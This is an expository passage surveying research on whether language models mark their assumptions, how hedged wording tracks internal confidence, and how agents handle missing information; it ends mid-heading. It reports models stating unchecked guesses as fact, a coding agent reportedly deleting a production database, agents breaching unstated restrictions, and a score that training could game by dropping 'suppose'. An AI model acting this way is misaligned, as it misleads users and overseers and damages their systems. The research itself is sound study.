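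Suppose a model writes, "What if there's a tent in the corner? Then the tree below has no room for its own tent, which is impossible. So the corner is empty." The claim that there is a tent in the corner is tentative and opens branch 1. The claim about the tree is derived, but it belongs to branch 1, so it is not a finding about the puzzle itself. The claim that the corner is empty is derived and belongs to the main line. A rule for discharging assumptions connects it to the branch, and this is the only way a tentative claim may affect the main line.

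For Tents, the discharge rule also applies when a model confirms an assumption because no contradiction arose. This is a reasonable way to record what models write, but an assumption isn't proved just because it hasn't yet led to a contradiction. When a model turns a guess into a conclusion, the graph could therefore record it as an ordinary discharge. The Sudoku rule is stricter because it requires a contradiction.

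### The missing denominator

None of these studies can show how often models mark the assumptions they make. Lee and colleagues count a premise as an Assumption only if the model marked it, so every Assumption in their data is marked. Berdoz and colleagues similarly tell their labeller to treat a claim as derived unless the model frames it as hypothetical.

An unmarked guess looks like any other inference. If the migration agent wrote "The live database has a last_name column, so the script will run" without checking the database, an annotator would probably label the first clause Fact or Reasoning.

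*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of everyday reasoning. Brad gazes into a fountain downtown and then walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. One model wrote that tall buildings block the view of the sky, so Brad saw a shooting star reflected in the water. The story mentions no buildings or reflection, but the model stated both as if the story had given them, as it did the fountain.

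One of the seven scores Salimi and colleagues use measures how much traces express uncertainty. They left it out of the training reward and chose measures that are harder for a model to game by hedging. The score can show whether a model hedges more after training, but it can't identify guesses that the model stated without hedging.

The share of assumptions that models mark could be high or low, depending on how many they leave unmarked. Lee and colleagues' traces contain about 6,900 marked assumptions. The models would have marked 91 percent of their assumptions if the traces also contained 700 unmarked ones, but 9 percent if they contained 69,000. Either number is possible because about 240,000 steps have other labels.

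Counting errors doesn't identify guesses either, because a lucky guess counts as a correct step and many wrong steps are arithmetic slips that involve no guess.

### How to count unmarked assumptions

To find the missing number, researchers need to decide whether a claim is an assumption without looking at how the model worded it. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) come close to doing this in *GRACE*. They gave ten models questions and the passages needed to answer them. Human annotators then checked whether the passages supported each step of 437 traces, either directly or by valid deduction, and agreed well, with a score of 0.82. The error categories include claims that no passage supports and steps that treat a possibility as a certainty.

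On the two sets of questions that required combining facts from several passages, 44 and 49 percent of steps failed the check. But Pham and colleagues chose traces on which their automatic judges had disagreed, so ordinary traces may have far fewer failures. The failures include contradictions and mix-ups as well as unsupported claims. Most importantly, the labels don't record whether the model presented the claim as tentative. The researchers also removed questions about hypothetical situations, where models would have good reason to suppose things.

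A model may also rely on a premise it never writes down. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) looks for such premises by translating each step into formal logic. If a solver program finds that the step doesn't follow from what came before, a language model proposes a premise that would fill the gap and labels it as coming from the supplied text or from common sense. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", the reasoner needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

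Counting every such premise would give far too many assumptions, since a model doesn't need to state, for example, that ages work in the usual way. The proposed premise may also not be the one the model used. On a set of tax-law questions, an automatic judge rated only 77 percent of the common-sense premises as necessary. The method fully validated only 15 percent of the traces on those questions, so it would leave much of the reasoning uncounted.

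*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) uses a more direct classification, in which GPT-5.2 labels each premise of an argument as explicitly stated or implicitly assumed. Nearly a third of the reconstructed arguments contained premises that the conclusion didn't need, and a solver then removed them. Researchers could apply the same steps to reasoning traces.

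Berdoz and colleagues' puzzle graphs already have a placeholder for premises that a model relies on but never states. Counting the placeholders would be easy, but the count would not yet be reliable. When the team checked 200 of the inferences in their graphs, 75.5 percent were fully correct, and most of the rest lacked a premise. Premises that the labeller missed could therefore distort the count of those the model left unstated.

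A study that combined these methods could estimate the share. It would use tasks in which the researchers know all the evidence available to the model, such as a fixed set of files. One group of annotators would judge whether that evidence established each premise. They would see the premise without its introductory word, so "suppose the structures match" and "since the structures match" would both appear as "the structures match". A second group would see the original sentences but not the evidence, and would judge whether the model had presented each premise as tentative.

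| | The model presents it as tentative | The model states it plainly |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence establishes it | Unneeded caution, or a supposition made for the sake of argument | Finding |
| The evidence doesn't establish it | Marked assumption | Unmarked assumption |

The share of assumptions that the model marks as tentative is the bottom-left cell divided by the bottom row's total. If 40 premises lacked support and the model presented 10 of them as tentative, the share would be 25 percent.

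Annotators would find claims from general knowledge the hardest to judge. When a model writes "most databases reject a query for a missing column", the claim doesn't come from the files, but it isn't a guess either. Annotators would need a separate category for such claims and a way to check them. The study would also need a version of Feng and colleagues' method to find only those unwritten premises that could change the answer.

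## Whether hedged wording matches measured confidence

Annotators can compare a model's wording with the evidence it had, and researchers can also compare it with the model's own confidence. If a model writes "the structures match" but would say something different on half of its attempts, the sentence sounds more certain than the model is. Faithful calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model's words convey and its internal confidence, whereas ordinary calibration compares confidence with how often the model is right.

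Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured faithful calibration one step at a time. They split each reasoning trace at its blank lines and gave every step two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness, D, is how certain the wording sounds, and C is an estimate of how confident the model is. The step's faithfulness score is:

F = 1 − |D − C|

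Suppose the migration agent writes "The structures almost certainly match". If the wording gets D = 0.9 and the agent's measured confidence is C = 0.6, the gap is 0.3 and F = 0.7. F would also be 0.7 if the agent had written something much more tentative, with D = 0.3, because the score measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction.

### Scoring the wording and the confidence

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive the wording was, using rated examples such as "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" (0.689) and "The answer is 100" (1.0) as a guide. Its ratings of short factual sentences correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.884, where 1 is perfect). For longer texts the correlation was only 0.629, which matters because a step in a trace can be a whole paragraph.

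Confidence is harder to measure, and Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways.

One estimate of a model's confidence starts with the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. It uses hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token, to pick out the tokens most closely related to the previous step. It averages their probabilities, then adds 40 percent of that average to 60 percent of the running score from earlier steps. If the running score is 0.9 and the new step's average is 0.5, the new score is 0.74. An uncertain step therefore also lowers the scores of the steps after it.

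Another method uses only token probabilities. At each position, it takes the five most likely next tokens and measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability among them. The score is about 0.2 if each token has a 20 percent chance, and about 0.6 if one has a 99 percent chance and the other four share the rest equally.

The last estimate uses resampling. The researchers return the model to the point just before a step and have it continue ten times. A small language model then checks whether each continuation is consistent with the original step. If seven of the ten are, C is 0.7. Because this takes a lot of compute, they test at most 20 steps per trace.

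### Wording follows confidence only weakly

Gani and colleagues ran these measurements on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, using questions in mathematics, science, law and everyday reasoning. They checked whether steps with more decisive wording also had higher confidence. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings always agreed, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

The table gives these correlations, along with the three estimates for a single trace. In that trace, QwQ-32B correctly classifies a sentence about powers of attorney as not overruling an earlier legal holding. The trace's wording is moderately decisive, with an average score of 0.565, and includes one statement of uncertainty.

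| Estimate of confidence | Correlation with wording, step by step | Confidence on the legal trace | F on the legal trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.210 | 0.726 | 0.747 |
| Token probabilities | 0.445 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Resampling | 0.163 | 0.880 | 0.615 |

All three correlations are positive, but only the one for token probabilities is more than slight. That correlation may partly reflect phrasing, since token probabilities measure how predictable the next words are.

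Resampling measures whether the model would make the same choice again, which can differ from whether it has good reason to. In one story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the model must say where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly chose the dashboard after three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1.0. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

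The researchers also averaged F across the range of confidence each model showed. The results were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. These averages look better than the correlations, but a model can get a high average without adjusting its wording at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.914 on competition mathematics, where its average decisiveness was 0.974 and its average hidden-state confidence was 0.943. A model that is nearly always confident and nearly always words its answers that way will score well even if its few hedges are in the wrong places.

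*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) discusses an older version of this average, which gives equal weight to every confidence level from 0 to 1. The paper puts leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and treats 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence. But such wording can score higher, even though readers can't learn anything about the model's confidence from it. A model that always sounded completely certain would score 0.5, while one that always sounded half certain would score 0.75, because its wording would be only 0.25 away from its confidence on average.

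When wording and confidence differed, the wording was more often too cautious than too bold. Under the hidden-state estimate, confidence exceeded the decisiveness of the wording in 65.4 percent of examples and fell short of it in 26.9 percent. Excess caution was also more common under the token-probability estimate, but under resampling the two were about equally common.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

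Two prompts that asked models to hedge honestly changed the average faithfulness score by about zero under all three estimates. One asked the model to express its confidence based only on its own perception. The other added the claim that the model had precise awareness of its internal uncertainty, and gave it 17 phrases with a number for each, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). The prompts often improved the answers, however. With the list of phrases, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 62.8 to 77.2 percent.

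Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
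| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.914 → 0.783 |

The fine-tuned models wrote far more hesitant text, but their measured confidence hardly changed. They seem to have learned the style of reasoning traces without the uncertainty that would justify the hesitant wording.

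Some of the drop in decisiveness may come from the rating method. One of the examples given to Gemini to guide its ratings consists only of questions, starting with "Are you open to changing your view?", and has a decisiveness of 0.011. If a fine-tuned model's reasoning often includes steps like "Is that right?", those steps will lower its average decisiveness even if its claims are worded as firmly as before.

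### Hedges can still predict errors

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, found that hedges are useful for predicting whether the final answer is right. Their method counts the hedges in a trace, such as "maybe", and the phrases that show the model checking its work, such as "let me check". It then calculates:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 2. With five checks the ratio would be 1, because the method assumes that a model that checks more has resolved more of its doubts. Since models hedge in different words, the method builds a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without using the correct answers.

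Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. Of the 5,455 reasoning traces, 1,384 contained no hedges, and 96.1 percent of those led to a correct answer. Accuracy across all the traces was about 80 percent, so the absence of hedges is good evidence that an answer is right. The presence of a hedge is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because these figures imply that traces with at least one hedge were still right about three-quarters of the time.

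Models differed greatly in how often they wrote reasoning traces without hedges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 53.3 percent of questions and answered 98.1 percent of those correctly. Qwen3 4B did so for only 4.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote just seven such traces, four of which had correct answers. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit hedges.

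When answers were ranked by the ratio, a randomly chosen right answer came out as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More familiar signals, such as the model's stated percentage and a method that compares ten separate answers, did about as well. Combining the ratio with the stated percentage raised the figure to 79 percent.

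*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even stronger pattern in competition mathematics. The researchers counted confident expressions, such as "So, no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm not 100% sure", in traces from four models. The answer was right 80 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model, when confident expressions outnumbered uncertain ones, and always wrong when uncertain expressions were more common.

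The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of that perfect record. Models that can't solve a problem often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit, which gives them many chances to express doubt. In the same study, a simple classifier used the model's hidden states, before the model had written a word, to predict whether it would solve the problem, and was right at least 96.7 percent of the time. The researchers caution that this signal may partly reflect how hard the question is, and the hedges could partly reflect that too.

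In Lee and colleagues' annotated traces, too, steps were correct more often when the models' comments endorsed them than when the comments expressed doubt.

### How training changes the markers

A model's habit of hedging depends heavily on how its developers trained it. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait", which models often write before reconsidering a step. In 18 cases, developers took a model that almost never wrote "wait" and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Median accuracy gains were 42.9 percentage points, yet the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. But when developers fine-tuned 14 such models on reasoning traces, 13 began writing it.

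Where a model already used the word "wait", reinforcement learning could make it more common or remove it. In one version of OLMo-3, reinforcement learning more than doubled how often the word appeared. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent, and it stopped using the word.

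They also tested whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to errors by inserting arithmetic errors into its partial solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1 percent of the solutions with an error and 19.9 percent of those without one. Afterward, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 percent. "Wait" had become a better sign of an error, but the model still often wrote it when there was none. If one step in 20 contained an error and the later rates applied, only about 13 percent of the uses of "wait" would follow an error.

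Rewarding only the final answer can also make a model reconsider less often. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and found that self-correction phrases such as "let me reconsider" became much rarer on AIME 2025 problems. Accuracy rose from 29.3 to 37.3 percent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.155 to 0.195.

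Their alternative adds a reward for telling good partial solutions from bad ones. During training, they stop the model at several points and make it answer immediately several times to see whether it is on course for the right answer. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, estimates confidence at each point. The model gets more reward when these estimates are higher at the promising points than at the others, and the reward does not directly depend on wording. This version reached 36.0 percent accuracy with a gap of 0.123, and it corrected itself about as often as the original model.

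Training can also remove hedges when the teacher model has information the student lacks. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained reasoning models to imitate copies of themselves that could see the solution. The trained models hedged, backtracked and checked less, even after accounting for their shorter traces. All five models that learned from full mathematical solutions also became less accurate, by up to 17 percent in relative terms.

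A teacher model that is given the solution has little need to write "wait" or "maybe". The student model learns the same confident wording but has to work without the solution. When Kaur and colleagues instead used a larger teacher that wasn't given the solution, the student they tested improved.

### Why both findings can be true

The weak correlations and the useful predictions are compatible because the two studies compare different things. Gani and colleagues compare a step's wording with the model's confidence in that step, while Pandey and colleagues compare the wording of a whole trace with whether the final answer is right. Hard questions tend to produce both hedges and errors, so hedges can predict errors even if they appear in the wrong sentences.

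Averages can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in single observations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave their answers. After averaging both measures within each combination of model, task and prompt, they found a correlation of 0.483. For individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. The study used numerical ratings, not hedges in a trace, but hedges could also match measured confidence better on average than in individual cases.

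Whether a model hedges may also carry more information than which hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated models' average confidence when using each expression in short answers, then ranked the expressions by confidence and compared the rankings across tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings had a correlation of 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as one of the expressions, but only 0.27 without it. "Probably" and "perhaps" had no stable order, but the model distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, and SELFDOUBT's best result relies on that coarse distinction.

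Finally, F is higher when the wording's decisiveness is closer to the model's confidence, while prediction only requires the right order. Suppose a model's confidence in three claims is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and its wording has a decisiveness of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The wording ranks the claims in the right order, but F is only 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50. If the model worded all three claims at 0.90, F would be at least 0.90 each time, but readers couldn't tell from the wording which claim the model was least confident in. This difference can't explain the weak step-level correlations, however, because those also depend only on order.

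An engineer could reasonably use hedged wording to decide which of an agent's traces to check first, but using it to decide which sentences the agent may store as facts would be much riskier.

### Suppositions need a different test

Faithful calibration assumes that every step makes a claim in which the model can have more or less confidence, but a supposition makes no such claim. Gemini's instructions for rating decisiveness have no category for suppositions, so it must rate them on the same scale as hedged claims.

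Here is how three steps from the migration agent's trace might score. The numbers are made up, but plausible.

| Step | D | C | F | What the step is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suppose the structures match." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A marked supposition |
| "The structures match." | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The same assumption, unmarked |
| "So the live database has a last_name column." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | A consequence of the supposition |

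The agent would raise its score, F, from 0.2 to 0.9 by deleting the word "suppose", which is the only sign to a reader that the agent hasn't checked its assumption. Training a model to maximise F could therefore teach it to stop marking its assumptions.

The third step gets a perfect score because C measures confidence given everything the agent has already written. When the researchers resample that step, the earlier "suppose" is still in the text, so all ten continuations may agree that the column exists. The agent is right to be confident that, if the structures match, the column exists. But the score would be the same if the agent then copied the sentence into its notes without the condition.

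Proof by contradiction makes the problem with C even clearer. A model that begins a proof with "Suppose there is a largest whole number" might write the same thing in all ten continuations, giving a confidence of 1.0 in a statement the proof is meant to refute. Resampling measures how likely the model is to make the supposition, not its confidence that the supposition is true.

Counting hedges doesn't solve this either. Wang and colleagues' word lists include "perhaps" and "I guess" but not "suppose" or "assume". If the agent stated all its guesses without hedging, SELFDOUBT might give its trace a ratio of zero. The migration might even succeed, but the engineer would still not know that the agent had never looked at the live database.

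Researchers could avoid these problems by labelling suppositions and whatever depends on them before scoring a trace. They would calculate F only for the remaining claims, and separately count how many suppositions the model marked and how often it presented their consequences as conditional. This would require reliable links between steps, the part of the annotation that automatic labellers currently do worst.

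## Whether agents state what they assume when information is missing

Experimenters can remove a fact that the task needs and count the assumptions that a model leaves unmarked, which they can't do just by reading traces. Suppose an engineer asks the migration agent to merge the name columns in "the customer database", but the shop has two customer databases. If the agent goes ahead without finding out which one the engineer meant, the experimenter knows it has assumed an answer, whatever it writes, and can check whether it stated that assumption.

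Removing information from a prompt has to leave the model a real choice. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), which studies code written by language models, counts something as an implicit assumption if the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently. For example, if a prompt asks for password hashing without naming a method, a program that uses MD5 will store different values from one that uses bcrypt. If the rest of the prompt allows only one possibility, the model can infer the missing fact instead of assuming it.

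### Questions without their subject

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, wrote complete and incomplete versions of 142 factual questions. One complete question is which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its incomplete version is "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models answered both versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the missing subject from the difficulty of the question.

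The models answered 98.3 percent of the complete questions. This is what they did with the 710 incomplete ones (142 for each model):

| Response to an incomplete question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the missing information or declined | 239 | 33.7% |
| Answered, and stated the assumed subject or noted the gap | 27 | 3.8% |
| Answered without mentioning the gap | 444 | 62.5% |

Only 5.7 percent of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information. The error rate among attempted answers was also higher for incomplete questions, at 52.0 percent, than for complete ones, at 39.1 percent.

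The 5.7 percent is approximate. The researchers found these statements by matching text strings, which could miss unusual phrasings, and some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged the models from stating what they had assumed. However, these problems seem very unlikely to account for most of the 444 answers that stated no assumption.

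Hedges gave users little warning of wrong answers. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Ranking the answers by how certain they sound would put a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 56 percent of the time (an AUROC of 0.56), compared with about 75 percent for Pandey and colleagues' ratio of hedges to checks. The figure is low mainly because, at these rates, about 70 percent of pairs are ties between two hedged or two unhedged answers, and each tie counts as half.

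The models also did not hedge much more when they were guessing at the subject. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sadi and colleagues scored only the replies a user would see, not the reasoning traces. They turned thinking off for two of the models and set it to the lowest available level for the other three. With more thinking, the models might have noticed more of the gaps, or they might have mentioned them in the trace and still left them out of the reply.

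Two human raters scored the replies and agreed closely, but both marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. Before the analysis, the researchers recoded 238 replies to incomplete questions, almost every case in which a model asked for clarification or declined to answer. Without this step, the study would have missed nearly all of this good behaviour. A benchmark that scores replies only as right or wrong also counts these requests as wrong, so it rewards a model for guessing.

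### Research agents that ask, assume or carry on

An agent that works for many steps has more chances to notice that something is missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web, read what they find and write a long report. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected 176 cases in which researchers added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The missing details were mostly limits on the question's scope (such as a place or period), exact technical terms, and preferences about the answer.

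Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in three existing test sets and sorted the agents' responses into three categories. "Ask" means the agent asked the user for clarification. "Assume" means it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and went ahead. "Unaware" means it went ahead without showing that it had recognised the gap. A language model did the sorting, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on 192 responses, with an agreement score of 0.92.

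Here are the rates when the researchers removed every kind of detail that a question contained.

| Agent | Test set | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
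| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents stated assumptions more often than Sadi and colleagues' models did, but how often depended heavily on the test set. DR Tulu did so in about an eighth of runs on two of the sets and half of the runs on the third. When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked for clarification in more than 9.5 percent of runs on any set. DR Tulu's low asking rates are not surprising, because its public version treats every message as a new question and so can't use a reply.

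Among the agents that went ahead, those labeled "Unaware" may have noticed the gap and written nothing about it, so the label means only that they didn't mention it. The labels draw on the agents' reasoning as well as their final answers, so the user may never have seen the assumption behind an "Assume" label.

When questions lacked details, the reports were much less useful but did not look worse. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's average score fell from 0.79 to 0.29 out of 1 when all the details were removed. For the two agents that cite sources, the share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly. One question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the citations in such a report would find that the evidence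 was real, although it concerned the wrong patients.

Wen and colleagues found that, in three of the four conditions, runs in which agents stated assumptions (Assume) lost more quality relative to the complete question than runs in which they stayed silent (Unaware). They suggest that this is because agents stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious, while the gaps in silent runs were often small enough to fill with a sensible guess.

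That explanation works even if stating an assumption always helps. Suppose an agent that doesn't state its assumptions loses 10 points on each of 80 questions with a small gap and 40 points on each of 20 questions with a large gap. Stating the assumption reduces either loss by 5 points. If the agent states its assumption on 5 of the small-gap questions and 15 of the large-gap ones, it loses an average of 27.5 points on those 20 questions and about 12 on the other 80. Stating assumptions looks harmful only because the agent did it mostly on the harder questions.

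The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating assumptions, which is that a person who reads "I have taken this to be about coughing up blood" can correct the agent straight away. The judge compares each report with the original, complete question, so a wrong assumption lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the agent states it. To measure the effect of stating assumptions, researchers could instruct agents to state them on a random half of the questions, and then let users reply.

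### Coding agents and the wrong target

A coding agent that guesses wrong can delete data. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an incident in which an agent working on a test system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. They built 69 maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. These range from explicit versions that name a single target to vague ones with phrases such as "the old one", which fit several.

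The agents ran without a person approving their commands. When they acted on an instruction with a clearly named target, they did exactly what was intended 67.9 percent of the time. With the vaguest targets, the rate fell to 8.6 percent, and in most of the remaining runs they changed something they shouldn't have.

How often an agent asks questions depends partly on its harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5 percent under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, but they didn't test this. The rate also depends on the model. Under OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent.

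Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in *AM-Bench*, where they ran five models under each of four harnesses. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs under the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent under the other three. How often an agent asks therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and a designer may be able to raise the rate without retraining the model.

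Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they were about as likely to go ahead when a mistake could do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested two versions of each job, one contained and one that affected shared or production systems. The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs on the contained versions and 64.0 percent on the others. The researchers suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, but a dangerous action does not. For the migration agent, the possible damage should matter more than the vagueness, since a guess that is good enough for a scratch copy may not be good enough for customers' names.

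Ji and colleagues scored agents only on what they changed. An agent that stated its guess before deleting the wrong branch got the same score as one that deleted it without stating a guess, so the study measures guessing but not whether agents disclosed their guesses.

Missing restrictions are harder to notice than missing targets. In one of Huang and colleagues' scheduling tasks, the full instructions forbid the agent to open secret material. The incomplete version leaves out the ban but still reads as complete, so an agent has little reason to ask about it. Across all the tasks, agents kept to the intended restrictions in 98.7 percent of runs with full instructions and 4.7 percent of runs when the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers estimated that compliance would have risen only to 9.4 percent if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with the full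 instructions.

### False claims in the user's question

Sometimes the user supplies the assumption. The question "Why does vitamin C cure colds?" presupposes that it does, and a model that answers by explaining how it works has accepted a claim that no one has established.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether reasoning helps models challenge false claims in a query. They worded each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations that supports the claim. The models they tested in December 2025 left 26 to 42 percent of the false claims unchallenged with reasoning on, and 28 to 55 percent with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, which also covers true and partly true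 claims, by 2 to 11 percent.

Forceful wording made the models less likely to object. With the most forceful wording, they left 37 to 70 percent of false claims unchallenged even with reasoning on. Those figures are hard to compare with the rest because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be doing what it was asked to do. Still, someone who later finds the article without the request couldn't tell that a one-sided article had been requested.

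Reasoning also made the models take sides more often instead of replying neutrally, which helped when they were right but made their mistakes more emphatic.

### Noticing a gap and telling the user

When a model guesses at missing information without telling the user, it may not have detected the gap, or it may have detected it and not mentioned it. These cases call for different remedies, because a model that already detects gaps may only need an incentive to mention them.

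In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had classed as ambiguous, such as one asking who played Annie without saying in which film. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised between 55 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, the same nine asked for clarification on 0.2 to 4.9 percent of them. Most asked for clarification even less often when they also had relevant Wikipedia passages.

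The gap is real but probably smaller than those numbers suggest, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7 percent of the ambiguous questions and 68.2 percent of the clear ones ambiguous, so it could hardly tell them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished them best, at 54.8 percent of the ambiguous questions and 30.4 percent of the clear ones. It evidently detected some real ambiguity but asked for clarification on only 2.3 percent of the ambiguous questions.

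Caution is also needed because a model that finds an ambiguity when told to look for one may not look when its task is to answer a question. In addition, Su and Cardie's categories did not include replies that state an interpretation without asking anything, such as "In the 1999 film, it was…", so some of the replies counted as plain answers may have stated one.

Measuring a model's hidden states avoids prompting it to look for missing information. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used questions that have no valid answer, such as what cot(−540°) equals, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a pattern in the hidden states that separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the models treated a question as invalid, while comparable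 random changes did not. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal but often fail to act on it. This is good evidence for impossible questions, but it is less clear whether the same holds for a missing database name.

The mismatch also occurs in models that write long reasoning traces, unlike those in Su and Cardie's study. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models answer questions they are able to recognise as unanswerable. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' study, the mismatch is visible in the text itself. They read 240 cases in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim, and in 57 percent of them the trace had expressed uncertainty, which someone who sees only the reply would miss.

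A model can also recognize that information is missing without knowing how much is missing or which fact it needs. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* describes models that rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one but tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), researchers removed a fact that a long proof needed. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 of the resulting statements unprovable, but it named the missing fact in its reasoning summaries in only 34 cases, and in 21 it wrongly identified provable facts as the problem. Summaries omit details, so the full traces may have identified the missing fact more often. Still, an agent that misidentifies the missing fact in its report will lead an engineer to check the wrong thing.

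### What agents know and don't report

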